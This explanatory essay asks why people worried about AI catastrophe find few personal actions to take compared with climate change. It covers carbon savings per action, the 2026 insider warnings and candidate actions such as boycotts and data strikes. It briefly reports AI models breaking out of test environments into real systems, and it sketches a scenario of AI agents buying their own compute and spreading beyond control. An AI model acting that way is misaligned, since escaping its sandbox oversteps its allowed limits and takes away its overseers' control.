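# Personal actions against AI risk: why they are scarce compared with climate change, and whether it matters

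## What counts as a personal action, and how the two problems differ

A personal action is a change in what people buy, use or do in daily life to reduce a public harm. Familiar examples from climate change include driving less, insulating the loft and eating less beef. Many people also fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill on a vast scale or permanently escape human control, but they have found very few personal actions to take against these risks. Anyone who wants to give them something useful to do has to decide whether that lack matters and what to ask for instead.

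A nurse who worries about the climate can quickly find something to do about it this week. She can turn down the thermostat, take the train to her sister's instead of flying, cook lentils instead of beef, or get a quote for a heat pump. Some of these steps save far more carbon than others, but each cuts emissions that her own household causes, and she can start without anyone's permission.

Her counterpart on the AI side is a real person, an arts and culture reporter in local news. In September 2026 she asked a friend in a group chat for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The friend covers AI for *Fortune* but still had trouble answering, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). The warning that prompted her question came from a researcher who had just resigned from an AI company, and he called on other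 AI researchers to act. People on social media suggested phoning legislators.

Other advice from that autumn was similar. On 10 September, *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10* (Craven, 2026), a newsletter that gives its American readers daily political tasks, responded to the news with a script for calling Congress. In late November, *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, told readers to pick one task and start that week. Its list begins with telling friends and family about one's concerns, posting about them on social media and contacting elected representatives. The arts reporter could do all of this without changing what she buys or uses.

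*Simple habbits to reduce AI risk* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the closest thing to a list of household tips, but the format fits AI risk awkwardly. Kendiukhov works on AI safety, and one of the habits is to keep AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running until the paid allowance runs out, rather than hand unused capacity back to the companies. Another is to keep a queue of research tasks ready for them. These habits make sense for someone who does safety research, and they are the opposite of giving up AI. The list also includes emailing representatives, which is the part that someone outside the field, such as an arts reporter, could copy.

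In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner attributes the difference in answers to the number of people who cause each problem. Billions of emitters cause climate change, while AI risk comes from a handful of companies plus a dozen or two states that matter. These companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The nurse contributes a little to climate change and can contribute less, but the arts reporter has no comparable part in a training run. The campaigner also suggests that this concentration may make AI the easier problem for a government, because there are fewer parties to restrain. Wiblin stresses that only a few thousand experts could build the systems in question, and that the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known locations.

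The campaigner adds a difference with the opposite effect. Restraint is harder to argue for with AI than with fossil fuels, because AI's benefits are large, with a cure for cancer among those promised, and its builders actively pursue them.

### Personal, political and self-protective action

Whether something counts as a personal action depends on its purpose and where it happens, and it can count even if it doesn't work. The nurse's heat pump counts, and so does deleting a chatbot account in the hope of slowing down the company that makes it, even if the company never notices. Deleting the account is an example of non-use, which means choosing not to use AI products, with or without making a public demand.

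Political action is an attempt to change what governments or companies do by voting, contacting officials, protesting or organising. A climate example is phoning a member of parliament about a bill to phase out gas boilers. An AI example is the "Stop the AI Race" march through San Francisco on 11 July 2026 (Huo 2026, in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). Talking to friends fits the definition less well. Wiblin recommends it because most people already want AI developed more carefully but do not yet rank the issue high enough for politicians to feel pressure. Talking to friends to raise that priority is an early step in organising, so it counts as political action.

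Self-protective action shields one's own household from a harm without making the harm less likely. Examples include buying an air conditioner before a hot summer and storing food and water in case an AI-run cyberattack takes down the power grid. Climate campaigners call society's version of this adaptation, and they long looked down on it. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, which calls that disdain a mistake, Al Gore described faith in adaptation as "a kind of laziness" in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008. There is nothing wrong with protecting one's household, but it doesn't address the arts reporter's question, and it would be no use against human extinction.

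Boycotts sit on the border between personal and political action. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a product until a named target meets a demand. It feels like a personal action because each participant changes what they buy, but when a boycott works, it does so politically, by pressuring a company to decide differently. A commuter who cycles to save petrol cuts emissions whether or not anyone else joins in. A motorist who refuses one oil company's petrol until it drops a drilling project, but buys from another company in the meantime, has not yet cut any emissions, and any effect depends on how the first company reacts. The same distinction applies to AI. A person who quietly cancels a chatbot subscription is practising non-use, whereas a thousand people who cancel together and announce that they will return when the company stops training larger models are running a boycott.

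Taking one action, or being asked to, can also change a person's willingness to take another, an effect called spillover. Spillover is positive if the nurse's heat pump gets her interested enough to join a campaign. It is negative if someone cancels a chatbot subscription, feels they have done their part, and never makes the call to Congress.

### Being able to act, and expecting it to work

Two beliefs help explain why a person does or does not act on a request. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the threat.

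A person can have high response efficacy but low self-efficacy. A tenant, for example, may be sure that a heat pump would cut emissions but be unable to get one because the landlord owns the boiler. A chatbot subscriber is often in the reverse position. They know that cancelling takes two minutes, but may well doubt that it would make an AI catastrophe any less likely.

Requests to worried people tend to address one belief more than the other. Craven's script mostly helps with self-efficacy. It provides links for finding one's senators and representative, blanks for the caller's name and postcode, and a set of demands, including a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed. Someone who has never rung a politician's office could read it aloud. Yet the same newsletter describes Congress as too terrified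 of the industry's lobbying money to act, so readers have reason to wonder whether the call will do anything.

Wiblin addresses that doubt by arguing that politicians fear public opinion, and above all fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about, so the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies do. This may be right, but it is a claim about millions of people, and Wiblin concedes that each person's effect is modest. A reader can accept this argument and still think that one more phone call changes nothing. So when someone reports low response efficacy, it is worth finding out whether they doubt that the action would work if many people took it or that their own contribution would count.

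### What an AI catastrophe is, and who expects one

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. People who fear one mostly describe a similar sequence. AI systems take over more of the work of building their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Progress then speeds up and becomes much harder to predict or control (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Meanwhile, nobody has a dependable way to give such systems the aims their makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes one possible result, sketched by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's reach.

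These fears predate current AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. The second figure should be smaller, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Both figures are therefore unreliable as estimates, but they suggest that many researchers did not think the risk negligible.

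The worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, by Nolan's count, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the number as more than 1,100.

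Several public warnings followed within a few days. On Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. A week later CNN reported that dozens of people in the industry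 had publicly backed Coxon (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

The resignation and the replies certainly happened. Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) confirms Coxon's posts and that two serving Anthropic employees agreed. CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, also covers the resignation and points out that such warnings are not new. It is much harder to say whether the warnings are right. VandeHei and Allen take them seriously but call them "impossible to validate or appraise", and stress that nobody was describing an imminent threat.

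One of the doubters' complaints is about motive, because talk of extinction makes a product sound all-powerful, raises a company's valuation and may invite rules that favor the leading companies. The suspicion is reasonable, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But it fits Coxon badly, because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also notes that the companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, which would give their staff grounds for alarm that outsiders lack.

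Another complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is about the lack of evidence. Forlini thinks the danger is serious but objects that Coxon named no project to shut down and produced no documents. The journalist Taylor Lorenz expects such vagueness to produce fear and "terrible policy". A Carnegie Mellon specialist in AI security takes a third position in CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026), and considers the risk of rogue AI real but the dire warnings misplaced.

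The size of the audience also doesn't show whether the warning is true. Coxon's posts passed 100 million views overnight, while a nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg points out that a belief can spread just because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. But the audience size matters to anyone who is asked the arts reporter's question, because a great many people saw the warning at once, and it came with almost no instructions.

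### Three questions

Non-use and boycotts are the obvious candidates to fill the gap, because they are the only common requests that affect what an ordinary person buys or uses. According to Axios, the backlash against AI until September 2026 was mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Giving up a chatbot might help with one of those and do nothing about catastrophe, so it matters which problem the request is meant to address.

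It is unclear whether the gap makes worried people disengage. When asked what people who feel disempowered should do, Coxon said he felt disempowered too, and suggested they push for more transparency from AI companies. The climate campaigner recalls that constant doomsday messages produced "a lot of denial and helplessness". That is a warning for anyone who leads with extinction, but it doesn't fit well with blaming the gap, because people felt helpless even though the climate movement offered plenty of household actions.

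AI risk has no equivalent of turning down the thermostat, so a worried person may go straight to political action, such as phoning a legislator or joining a march. Legislators had noticed the alarm. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Craven and Wiblin both tell their readers to contact their representatives, but many of those readers may do nothing if the only task they are offered is one they find daunting.

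## What people can do about climate change at home, and how much it cuts

People can cut their household emissions by changing what they eat, how they travel, how they heat and power their homes, and what they do with their rubbish. The savings differ greatly. Living without a car for one year cuts emissions by roughly as much as recycling everything for ten years.

### What each action saves

Researchers measure savings in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. In *The climate mitigation gap* (2017), Wynes and Nicholas published an early ranking of actions, based on 148 scenarios from 39 sources. They assumed that people take each action as far as possible, so a plant-based diet means eating no meat, and recycling means recycling everything possible for a year. In *Quantifying the potential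 for climate change mitigation of consumption options* (2020), Ivanova, Barrett and colleagues screened nearly 7,000 papers and pooled the results of 53, including the 2017 ranking, so the two columns below overlap a little.

Tonnes of CO2-equivalent saved per person per year (for flights, per return trip), with the range across studies in brackets:

| Family | Action | Wynes and Nicholas | Ivanova and colleagues |
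|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Live without a car | 2.4 | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.6) |
| Travel | Switch from a petrol car to an electric one | – | 2.0 (−1.9 to 5.4) |
| Travel | Take one fewer long-haul return flight | 1.6 | 1.9 (0.7 to 4.5) |
| Travel | Take one fewer medium-length return flight | – | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.5) |
| Diet | Eat a plant-based or vegan diet | 0.8 | 0.9 (0.4 to 2.1) |
| Diet | Eat a vegetarian diet | – | 0.5 (0.01 to 1.5) |
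| Home energy | Buy renewable electricity | near 0 in Britain, high on fossil-fuelled grids | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.5) |
| Home energy | Install a heat pump | – | 0.8 |
| Home energy | Turn the heating down by 1–3°C | – | 0.1 |
| Home energy | Replace the light bulbs | 0.1 | – |
| Recycling | Recycle everything possible | 0.2 | – |
| Recycling | Compost or otherwise treat unavoidable food waste | – | 0.03 |

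Some of the ranges are very wide. An electric car saves about 2 tonnes on average, but on a grid that burns a lot of coal it can cause more emissions than the petrol car it replaces. Savings from renewable electricity can also be double counted. A supplier may sell a "green" tariff using power from wind farms that would have run anyway, in which case switching to it doesn't cut emissions.

Wynes and Nicholas's largest estimate, 58.6 tonnes a year for having one fewer child, doesn't belong in the table. It counts half of the child's future emissions toward each parent, a quarter of each grandchild's and so on, all at historical rates. The estimate would be much smaller if later generations used cleaner energy, such as wind power to heat their homes. Deciding whether to have a child also isn't really a change in daily life.

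Newer estimates mostly agree with the old ones. The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, published a synthesis in 2025. According to WRI's *The Effective Impact of Behavioral Shifts in Energy, Transport, and Food*, living without a car saves 78 times as much as composting. WRI's *19 Ways to Help the Climate, Ranked* estimates that going vegan saves 30 times as much as composting, and elsewhere WRI says a fully vegan diet saves nearly a tonne a year. Together these figures imply that composting saves about 0.03 tonnes a year and giving up a car about 2.5, close to the numbers in the table. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because WRI based its synthesis on existing reviews rather than new measurements.

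A global model from the same year gives a different order. *Unlocking global carbon reduction potential by embracing low-carbon lifestyles* (Guan, Shan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 21 changes among households in 116 countries that emit more than 4.6 tonnes per person. A healthy vegan diet cut total emissions by 8.3 per cent, while driving less, working from home and halving air travel each cut them by 1.4 to 3.6 per cent. Diet ranks higher partly because everyone eats, whereas many people rarely or never fly, and partly because the model only halved air travel. Someone who takes two long-haul holidays a year would still cut their emissions most by giving up those flights.

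### One household's total

Suppose the nurse lives with her husband and they start from the European average, which Ivanova and colleagues put at 7.5 tonnes per person, or 15 for the couple. Each year they take the train instead of one medium-length return flight (saving 0.6 tonnes each), eat vegetarian food (0.5), heat their home with a heat pump (0.8) and recycle everything they can (0.2). Together these save 2.1 tonnes each, or 4.2 for the household, a cut of 28 per cent. If they also give up their car, they save another 2 tonnes each, which brings the household's cut to 8.2 tonnes, a little over half of its original emissions.

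Turning down the thermostat would cut at most another 0.1 tonnes each, and probably less now that the heat pump has lowered the emissions from each degree of heating. Recycling contributes 0.4 tonnes to the total cut, or nothing if they already recycled. Even after all this, the couple would emit 3.4 tonnes each. Ivanova and colleagues calculate that the world average must fall to about 2.8 tonnes by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C.

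The sum is rough because each number comes from studies with their own assumptions about how people live now, and it gets rougher as more options are added. The ten best options in Ivanova and colleagues' review together save 9.2 tonnes, which is more than the average European emits. WRI's 11 changes save 6.53 tonnes, slightly more than the world average of 6.28. Totals this large are plausible only for people who drive, fly and eat a lot of meat. According to WRI, 89 per cent of the world's people have never been on a plane, so they can't save anything by flying less.

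### Why the savings add up, and where they leak

The nurse can do this arithmetic because ordinary consumption causes most emissions. Ivanova and colleagues link 65 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to households, through the fuel they burn and the production of what they buy. Sahari, Salo and Sandman (2024) give a figure of up to 72 per cent in *The role of socio-demographic and psychological factors in shaping individual carbon footprints*.

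Cutting your own emissions, such as by cycling to work, helps whether or not anyone else joins in, because greenhouse gases mix and build up in the atmosphere and each tonne avoided reduces warming by the same tiny amount. With many other public problems, one person's contribution helps only if enough others contribute too, as with a flood wall, which protects nobody when only half of it is built.

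Her choices affect emissions less directly when she buys something than when she burns fuel herself. If she skips a flight, the plane usually still takes off, and her decision saves almost no fuel. But airlines respond to total demand, and occasionally one more unsold seat leads an airline to drop a service. A passenger's share of the fuel is therefore a reasonable estimate of the average saving from skipping a flight.

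Some of the emissions cut is lost when people spend the money they have saved, which economists call the rebound effect. If the couple sell their car and put the money towards a holiday in Thailand, much of the cut is lost. Rebound can also happen at home, when a family insulates the loft and then turns the heating up because warmth has become cheaper. Guan and colleagues estimate that spending the savings elsewhere offsets between 6.5 and 45.8 per cent of the expected cut, depending on what people buy. For the nurse's household, that would reduce the cut from 8.2 tonnes to between 7.7 and 4.4. The table leaves out rebound because neither Wynes and Nicholas nor Ivanova and colleagues counted it.

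A legal cap on emissions can also cancel savings. The European Union limits emissions from power stations and from flights within Europe by issuing a restricted number of permits, which companies can trade. When a nurse in France takes the train to Rome instead of flying, the airline needs slightly fewer permits, and a power company can buy the spare ones and burn more gas. The EU withdraws some surplus permits from the market, so only part of the saving is cancelled. The cap doesn't cover cattle, so it doesn't cancel what she saves by eating lentils instead of beef. Where a cap is tight, lowering it further may cut emissions more than flying less would.

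### What people do, and what they believe works

The actions most people already take tend to save little carbon. The University of Geneva's *Why We Overestimate the Positive Impact of Our Actions on the Climate*, which describes a 2026 study of nearly 3,000 people and 32 actions, suggests using rarity as a clue, because actions that fewer people take tend to save more. Actions that take more money, time or effort also usually save more.

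Habit and uncertainty about what to do hold people back more than unwillingness does. *Sustainable Choices*, the protocol for a trial of an online programme, cites international surveys in which most people said they would act on climate change but 46 per cent were unsure what to do. In a Swedish survey, 7 in 10 respondents named habit as a barrier.

Asking people to change has a modest effect. WRI combined its carbon estimates with evidence from programmes that reached more than 1.3 million people, and found that they typically raised take-up by about 10 percentage points compared with control groups. WRI therefore says that such programmes achieve about a tenth of the theoretical saving, or 0.63 of a possible 6.53 tonnes per person. The average is low because the programmes persuade few additional people to act, but a person who gives up a car still saves the full 2 tonnes or so.

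How many people change their behaviour also depends on how they are encouraged to do it. WRI's *Calculating Climate Behavior Change Wins at Scale* estimates that information alone shifts about 6 people in 100, while changing the default option shifts about 14. New York City's public hospitals made plant-based meals the default for inpatients, with meat available on request, and cut food-related emissions by 36 per cent. Infrastructure can change habits too. After years of investment in cycling, the share of trips made by bicycle in Bogotá rose from 0.58 per cent in 1996 to 9 per cent in 2017.

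Many people who want to help also misjudge which actions help most. For *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,895 Americans and had about a third of them rank 21 personal actions by how much carbon each saves. These participants greatly overrated recycling and efficient appliances and underrated skipping a long flight. Liberals and conservatives made similar mistakes, as did people of different ages and incomes.

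The answer key in this experiment has problems, so some of the answers it counted as errors may have been reasonable. It ranks not getting a dog above skipping a transatlantic flight, and Fortune (2025) reported this as one of the three most underrated choices. But the key draws on Ivanova and colleagues' review, whose median saving for not having a pet is only about 0.3 tonnes. Wynes and Nicholas also considered dogs but left them out because they found only two studies, which disagreed. The key also ranks a vegetarian diet above a vegan one.

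The findings on recycling and flying are much more reliable, because the Geneva team found the same pattern with a different list of actions. Recycling was the most overrated of the low-impact actions, and giving up air travel was among the most underrated of the high-impact ones. The team's explanation is that people hear about recycling constantly, so it comes to mind easily, and that they like to think well of what they already do.

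These beliefs are fairly easy to correct, but it is harder to get people to act on the correction. A week after seeing the right ranking, participants still judged the actions more accurately, but their overall shift towards more effective actions had faded. They also became less willing to vote or march for the climate, an example of negative spillover.

### Who promoted these actions, and what critics object to

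Schools and governments taught people the small actions first. Wynes and Nicholas found 216 recommended actions in ten Canadian high school science textbooks, but only eight were on their own list of the most effective. Seven of the books recommended recycling, and two mentioned avoiding air travel. Official advice from the EU, the United States, Canada and Australia also focused on smaller actions. More recent advice can be better. For example, the United Nations' *Actions for a healthy planet* now says that living without a car can save up to 2 tonnes a year.

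The oil company BP also played a part by launching a calculator in 2004 that invited people to work out their personal "carbon footprint", the emissions caused by everything they use and buy. BP did a lot to popularise the phrase, but WRI goes a little too far in saying that BP originated the concept, since researchers were already measuring "ecological footprints" in the 1990s. Environmental bodies later took up footprint calculators too. According to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund promote them despite limited evidence that they work.

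Critics accuse BP of shifting responsibility from producers to consumers. A footprint assigns emissions to whoever buys the final product, so the emissions from petrol count toward the commuter who burns it, and none count toward the company that drilled for the oil. People who focus on their own footprints may give less attention to the company or the laws that govern it. Bloomberg's *Australia Voted for Climate Action. Here's How Elections Impact Carbon Cuts* cites research that the fossil fuel industry spent hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on marketing that stressed consumers' decisions over its own business model.

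The accounting behind a footprint is sound, but it doesn't determine who is to blame. One could just as well assign a commuter's emissions to BP, or to the government that built a motorway instead of a railway. Ivanova and colleagues say their focus on consumption should not shift responsibility to consumers. It is less clear how much harm the footprint calculator did. WRI says the campaign worked, and people do talk about their footprints, but that doesn't show they would otherwise have demanded tougher regulation.

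Defenders of personal action reply that BP drills for oil because people buy petrol, and that this is true whoever points it out. If everyone above Guan and colleagues' 4.6-tonne threshold, about 24 per cent of the population they studied, adopted the full set of changes, emissions would fall by 10.4 billion tonnes before any rebound, nearly a third of the global household footprint. WRI also cites an estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, that changes in behaviour could cut global emissions by up to 70 per cent by 2050. That estimate assumes that governments and industry make the changes possible, for example that cities build bike lanes for people to use, so it supports both sides of the argument.

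Personal conduct may also make advocates more credible. Opponents can easily criticise a campaigner who flies to every conference, and listeners may wonder whether she believes her own warnings. The nurse, by contrast, can tell a sceptical colleague what her heat pump cost and whether the house is warm in January. The benefit here is persuasion rather than the emissions avoided directly, and it matters most for people with an audience. A 2022 study led by Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, gives some support to the broader idea that people influence one another. It built this influence into a climate model and found that it sped up emissions cuts, Bloomberg reports.

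### One vote against one flight

Both sides of that dispute would benefit from knowing how much carbon a political action saves. In *Want to make an impact on climate change?* (2021), Seth Wynes, co-author of the 2017 ranking, explains how he and his colleagues estimated this for a vote in Canada's 2019 federal election. The Liberals, who won, planned to cut emissions, while the Conservatives wanted to scrap the federal carbon tax. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *The Climate Impact of Your Vote* puts the difference between the two platforms at 100 million tonnes a year by 2030.

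The researchers estimated the emissions that the winning policies would avoid, allowing for the chance that a later government would reverse them. They then divided the savings among voters, as a carbon calculator divides a plane's emissions among its passengers. A typical voter who had chosen a winning candidate was credited with saving 34.2 tonnes, about 21 times Wynes and Nicholas's figure of 1.6 tonnes for a transatlantic return flight. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* accordingly says that one vote could be more than 20 times as effective as skipping a long flight.

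That ratio depends largely on crediting the 34.2 tonnes only to people who voted for the winner in their own district. When the researchers divided the savings among all voters, each got 6.7 tonnes, or about four flights. The 34.2 tonnes also accumulate over 3.4 years, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada. Someone who gives up one transatlantic trip a year for that long saves about 5.4 tonnes, so the vote saves roughly six times as much.

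A deeper problem is that sharing out credit for an election doesn't measure what one ballot changed. If a single Liberal voter had stayed at home, Canada would almost certainly have had the same government and the same climate policy. Wynes also describes a method that multiplies the chance of casting the deciding ballot by what is at stake. He puts that chance at one in 10 million at best for a swing-state voter in the 2020 US election. At those odds, if the outcome made a difference of 100 million tonnes, one vote would cut 10 tonnes on average, which is still as much as several flights emit. In a safe seat, it would cut almost nothing.

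Estimating how much a vote cuts emissions requires parties with clearly different plans and a winner that carries them out. Bloomberg reports that the 2020 US presidential election was too complicated to evaluate because nobody could say what Congress would pass. For the 2025 Canadian election, Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Cool the Planet with Your Vote* estimates a cut of 135.4 tonnes per pro-climate voter over ten years, but warns that the federal budget and an agreement with Alberta may change the figure.

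Madalina Vlasceanu, who co-wrote the study of misjudged actions, infers from the Canadian vote that all collective actions are far more effective than lifestyle changes, though she adds that nobody has yet measured this. One election is weak evidence about marches, petitions and phone calls, which don't choose a government. The case for voting is strongest in a close race between parties with very different climate plans, and even then people can both vote and skip the flight.

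## Why AI risk offers so few personal actions

People worried about AI have little to change at home, mainly because asking a chatbot a question doesn't cause a catastrophe the way burning petrol causes warming. The danger they fear comes from a few companies building ever more capable systems, and ordinary users contribute to that only indirectly, mostly through the money and data they provide.

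### What good climate actions have in common

Cycling to work, skipping a flight and eating lentils instead of beef share five features, which make a rough test for any proposed personal action:

1. Ordinary consumption causes part of the harm. Households account for about two-thirds of emissions.
2. Each unit avoided reduces the harm, whatever other people do. If the nurse burns less petrol, her saving still counts when her neighbour buys a bigger car.
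3. People can count the effect, as with the tonnes saved by skipping a flight.
4. Most people can do it.
5. People can repeat it, and others can see it. Lunch comes round every day, and colleagues notice what is on the plate.

This test is a rule of thumb, and even good climate actions can fall short of it. Tenants can't install a heat pump, for example, and most people who buy one do so only once. An action that fails the test can still be worthwhile. A vote achieves little unless many others vote the same way, yet it may cut more carbon than skipping a flight. The test only shows whether someone can do the action alone, this week, and know that it helped a little, which is the particular appeal of household climate actions.

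### Six candidates

The table applies the test to six things that people worried about AI catastrophe might do, with a climate action for comparison.

| Action | Cuts consumption that causes harm | Helps whatever others do | Has a countable effect | Open to most people | Repeatable and visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating less beef (for the climate) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not using AI | Partly | Unclear | No | Partly | Partly |
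| Cancelling a subscription | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Partly |
| Paying a developer thought safer | No | Unclear | No | Partly | Partly |
| Selling shares in AI companies | No | No | No | No | No |
| Withholding data | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Protecting artwork from scraping | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

Nobody can count how much any of the six reduces the risk. A little less carbon means a little less warming, but an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a small action can at most make it slightly less likely. Nobody knows how much less likely, and nobody could check an estimate. The arts reporter can count the dollars she stops paying a chatbot company, but she can't convert them into a reduction in risk.

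Not using AI is partly comparable to cutting consumption, because users bring in revenue and a popular product attracts investors. But the model a person declines to use already exists, and the fear is mostly about its successors. Leaving may not even hurt the company. In the online discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a commenter with a free account points out that quitting would save OpenAI computing costs, though it might also damage investors' trust.

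Most people can avoid chatbots at home, but many can't at work. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that most of the artists surveyed strongly disliked generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media) and chose not to use it. Their clients still used it, and one 3D artist who avoids image generators had to work from AI images that clients sent. Other people also can't easily see that someone is avoiding chatbots.

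Cancelling an AI subscription takes a known amount of revenue from a known company. However, only subscribers can do this, and they can't do it again the next month. Other people won't know about it unless the subscriber tells them.

Paying an AI developer that seems safer is like switching to a green electricity tariff. In 2024, a participant in the forum discussion *Cancelling GPT subscription* considered dropping to OpenAI's free version while keeping a paid plan with Anthropic. This moves money from one frontier developer to another. It would help if the more careful company's success made the whole industry more careful, but it would do harm if it sped up the race. Even the safer developer may not be very safe, since Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

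Selling shares is the weakest option. It doesn't reduce consumption, and someone else has to buy each share, so the company keeps its capital. If enough investors sold, the share price might fall and the company might find it harder to raise money, but that would take a campaign. Many people also own such shares only through a pension fund that someone else manages.

Withholding data is a more plausible personal action, because companies train models on what ordinary people write and draw. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes "data strikes", in which people delete or withhold their data. Some fan fiction writers, for example, have taken their stories off the public web. But a large model learns from so much text that one person's stories make almost no difference, and a developer can use someone else's instead.

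Artists can also run their pictures through software that makes small changes intended to stop a model from copying their style. They can do this with every new picture and recommend it to other artists, so it passes the last part of the test. It may protect an illustrator's livelihood, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't make the next frontier model any less dangerous.

People have tried to invent better personal actions. Ladish (2023), in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and decided to give $240 each to GovAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations that work on risks from AI. The idea comes from carbon offsets, which aim to cancel a stated number of tonnes of emissions. But nobody knows how many donated dollars undo the harm of one subscription dollar, so matching them one for one is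 arbitrary.

A commenter on *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* also defends offsets as a signal. A public offset costs money, so it shows others that the donor is serious, which could help people coordinate. The commenter compares this to being vegan, which may also matter more as a signal than for its direct effect. This is a fair argument for making a donation public, but the donation would do just as much good without the subscription.

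### The same choice, judged by its carbon

Not using AI is much more effective when the harm is AI's own carbon footprint. Data centres run on electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, and someone who generates fewer videos causes them to use a little less. People can estimate the saving, and it doesn't depend on what anyone else does. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) offers tips for individuals and groups who want to use AI responsibly, though it says this advice has a looser scientific basis than the rest of the work.

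The savings are small, however. In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, Masley argues that a change that cuts a tiny share of one person's emissions would cut only the same tiny share of the world's if everybody made it. An action can pass most of the test and still hardly matter. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) describes how researchers even calculated the energy it takes to thank a chatbot, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that politeness to chatbots wastes computing power.

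Carbon emissions are nevertheless a common reason for avoiding AI. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) grouped the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for not using AI tools. The most common theme was the environment, with 25 responses, followed by general concerns about AI companies and their practices (24) and mistrust of the systems (13). Catastrophe was not among the themes. These are small numbers from one profession, but they are a reason not to assume that people who avoid AI do so because they fear extinction.

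### What opponents of AI do

Opponents of AI do have practical things to do, mostly about other harms. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit forums to look for such actions. Of these forums, 21 were for people who oppose, defend or argue about AI, and four were about AI in general. The posts run from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026.

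A keyword search for 46 known tools and actions found 23,913 posts. A language model then classified 3,312 of them as describing a concrete action against AI, and its classifications agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 378 posts. A post counted if it proposed an action, asked how to carry it out or discussed it in some depth, whether or not the poster had taken it. The team also examined 465 threads about nine of the tools and found only 57 in which anyone claimed to have used one.

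The researchers also counted how often the posts named particular tools or campaigns, with one post able to name several:

| Type of action | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Image cloaking (altering pictures to protect them from AI training) | 953 |
| Detecting AI-made text or images | 918 |
| Blocking the programs that collect training data | 140 |
| Boycott or migration to another service | 79 |
| Data poisoning (sabotaging training data) | 70 |
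| Traps for data-collecting programs | 39 |
| Legal action and regulation | 26 |
| Opting out of training | 17 |

Image cloaking and detection make up 83 per cent of the mentions. Cloaking is meant to protect art. In the general forums, 43 per cent of the posts on detection were about schoolwork, including essays and plagiarism.

Even the 79 mentions of boycott or migration have little to do with catastrophe. Cara, an image-sharing platform for artists, accounts for 62 of them, and QuitGPT, a campaign to leave ChatGPT, accounts for 15. The other two refer to PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

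These counts probably understate how common fear of catastrophe is among people who act. The team found many of its forums by searching for phrases such as "AI art theft" and "AI scraping". It left out a forum about keeping advanced AI under human control, and the keyword list had no terms for protests or lobbying.

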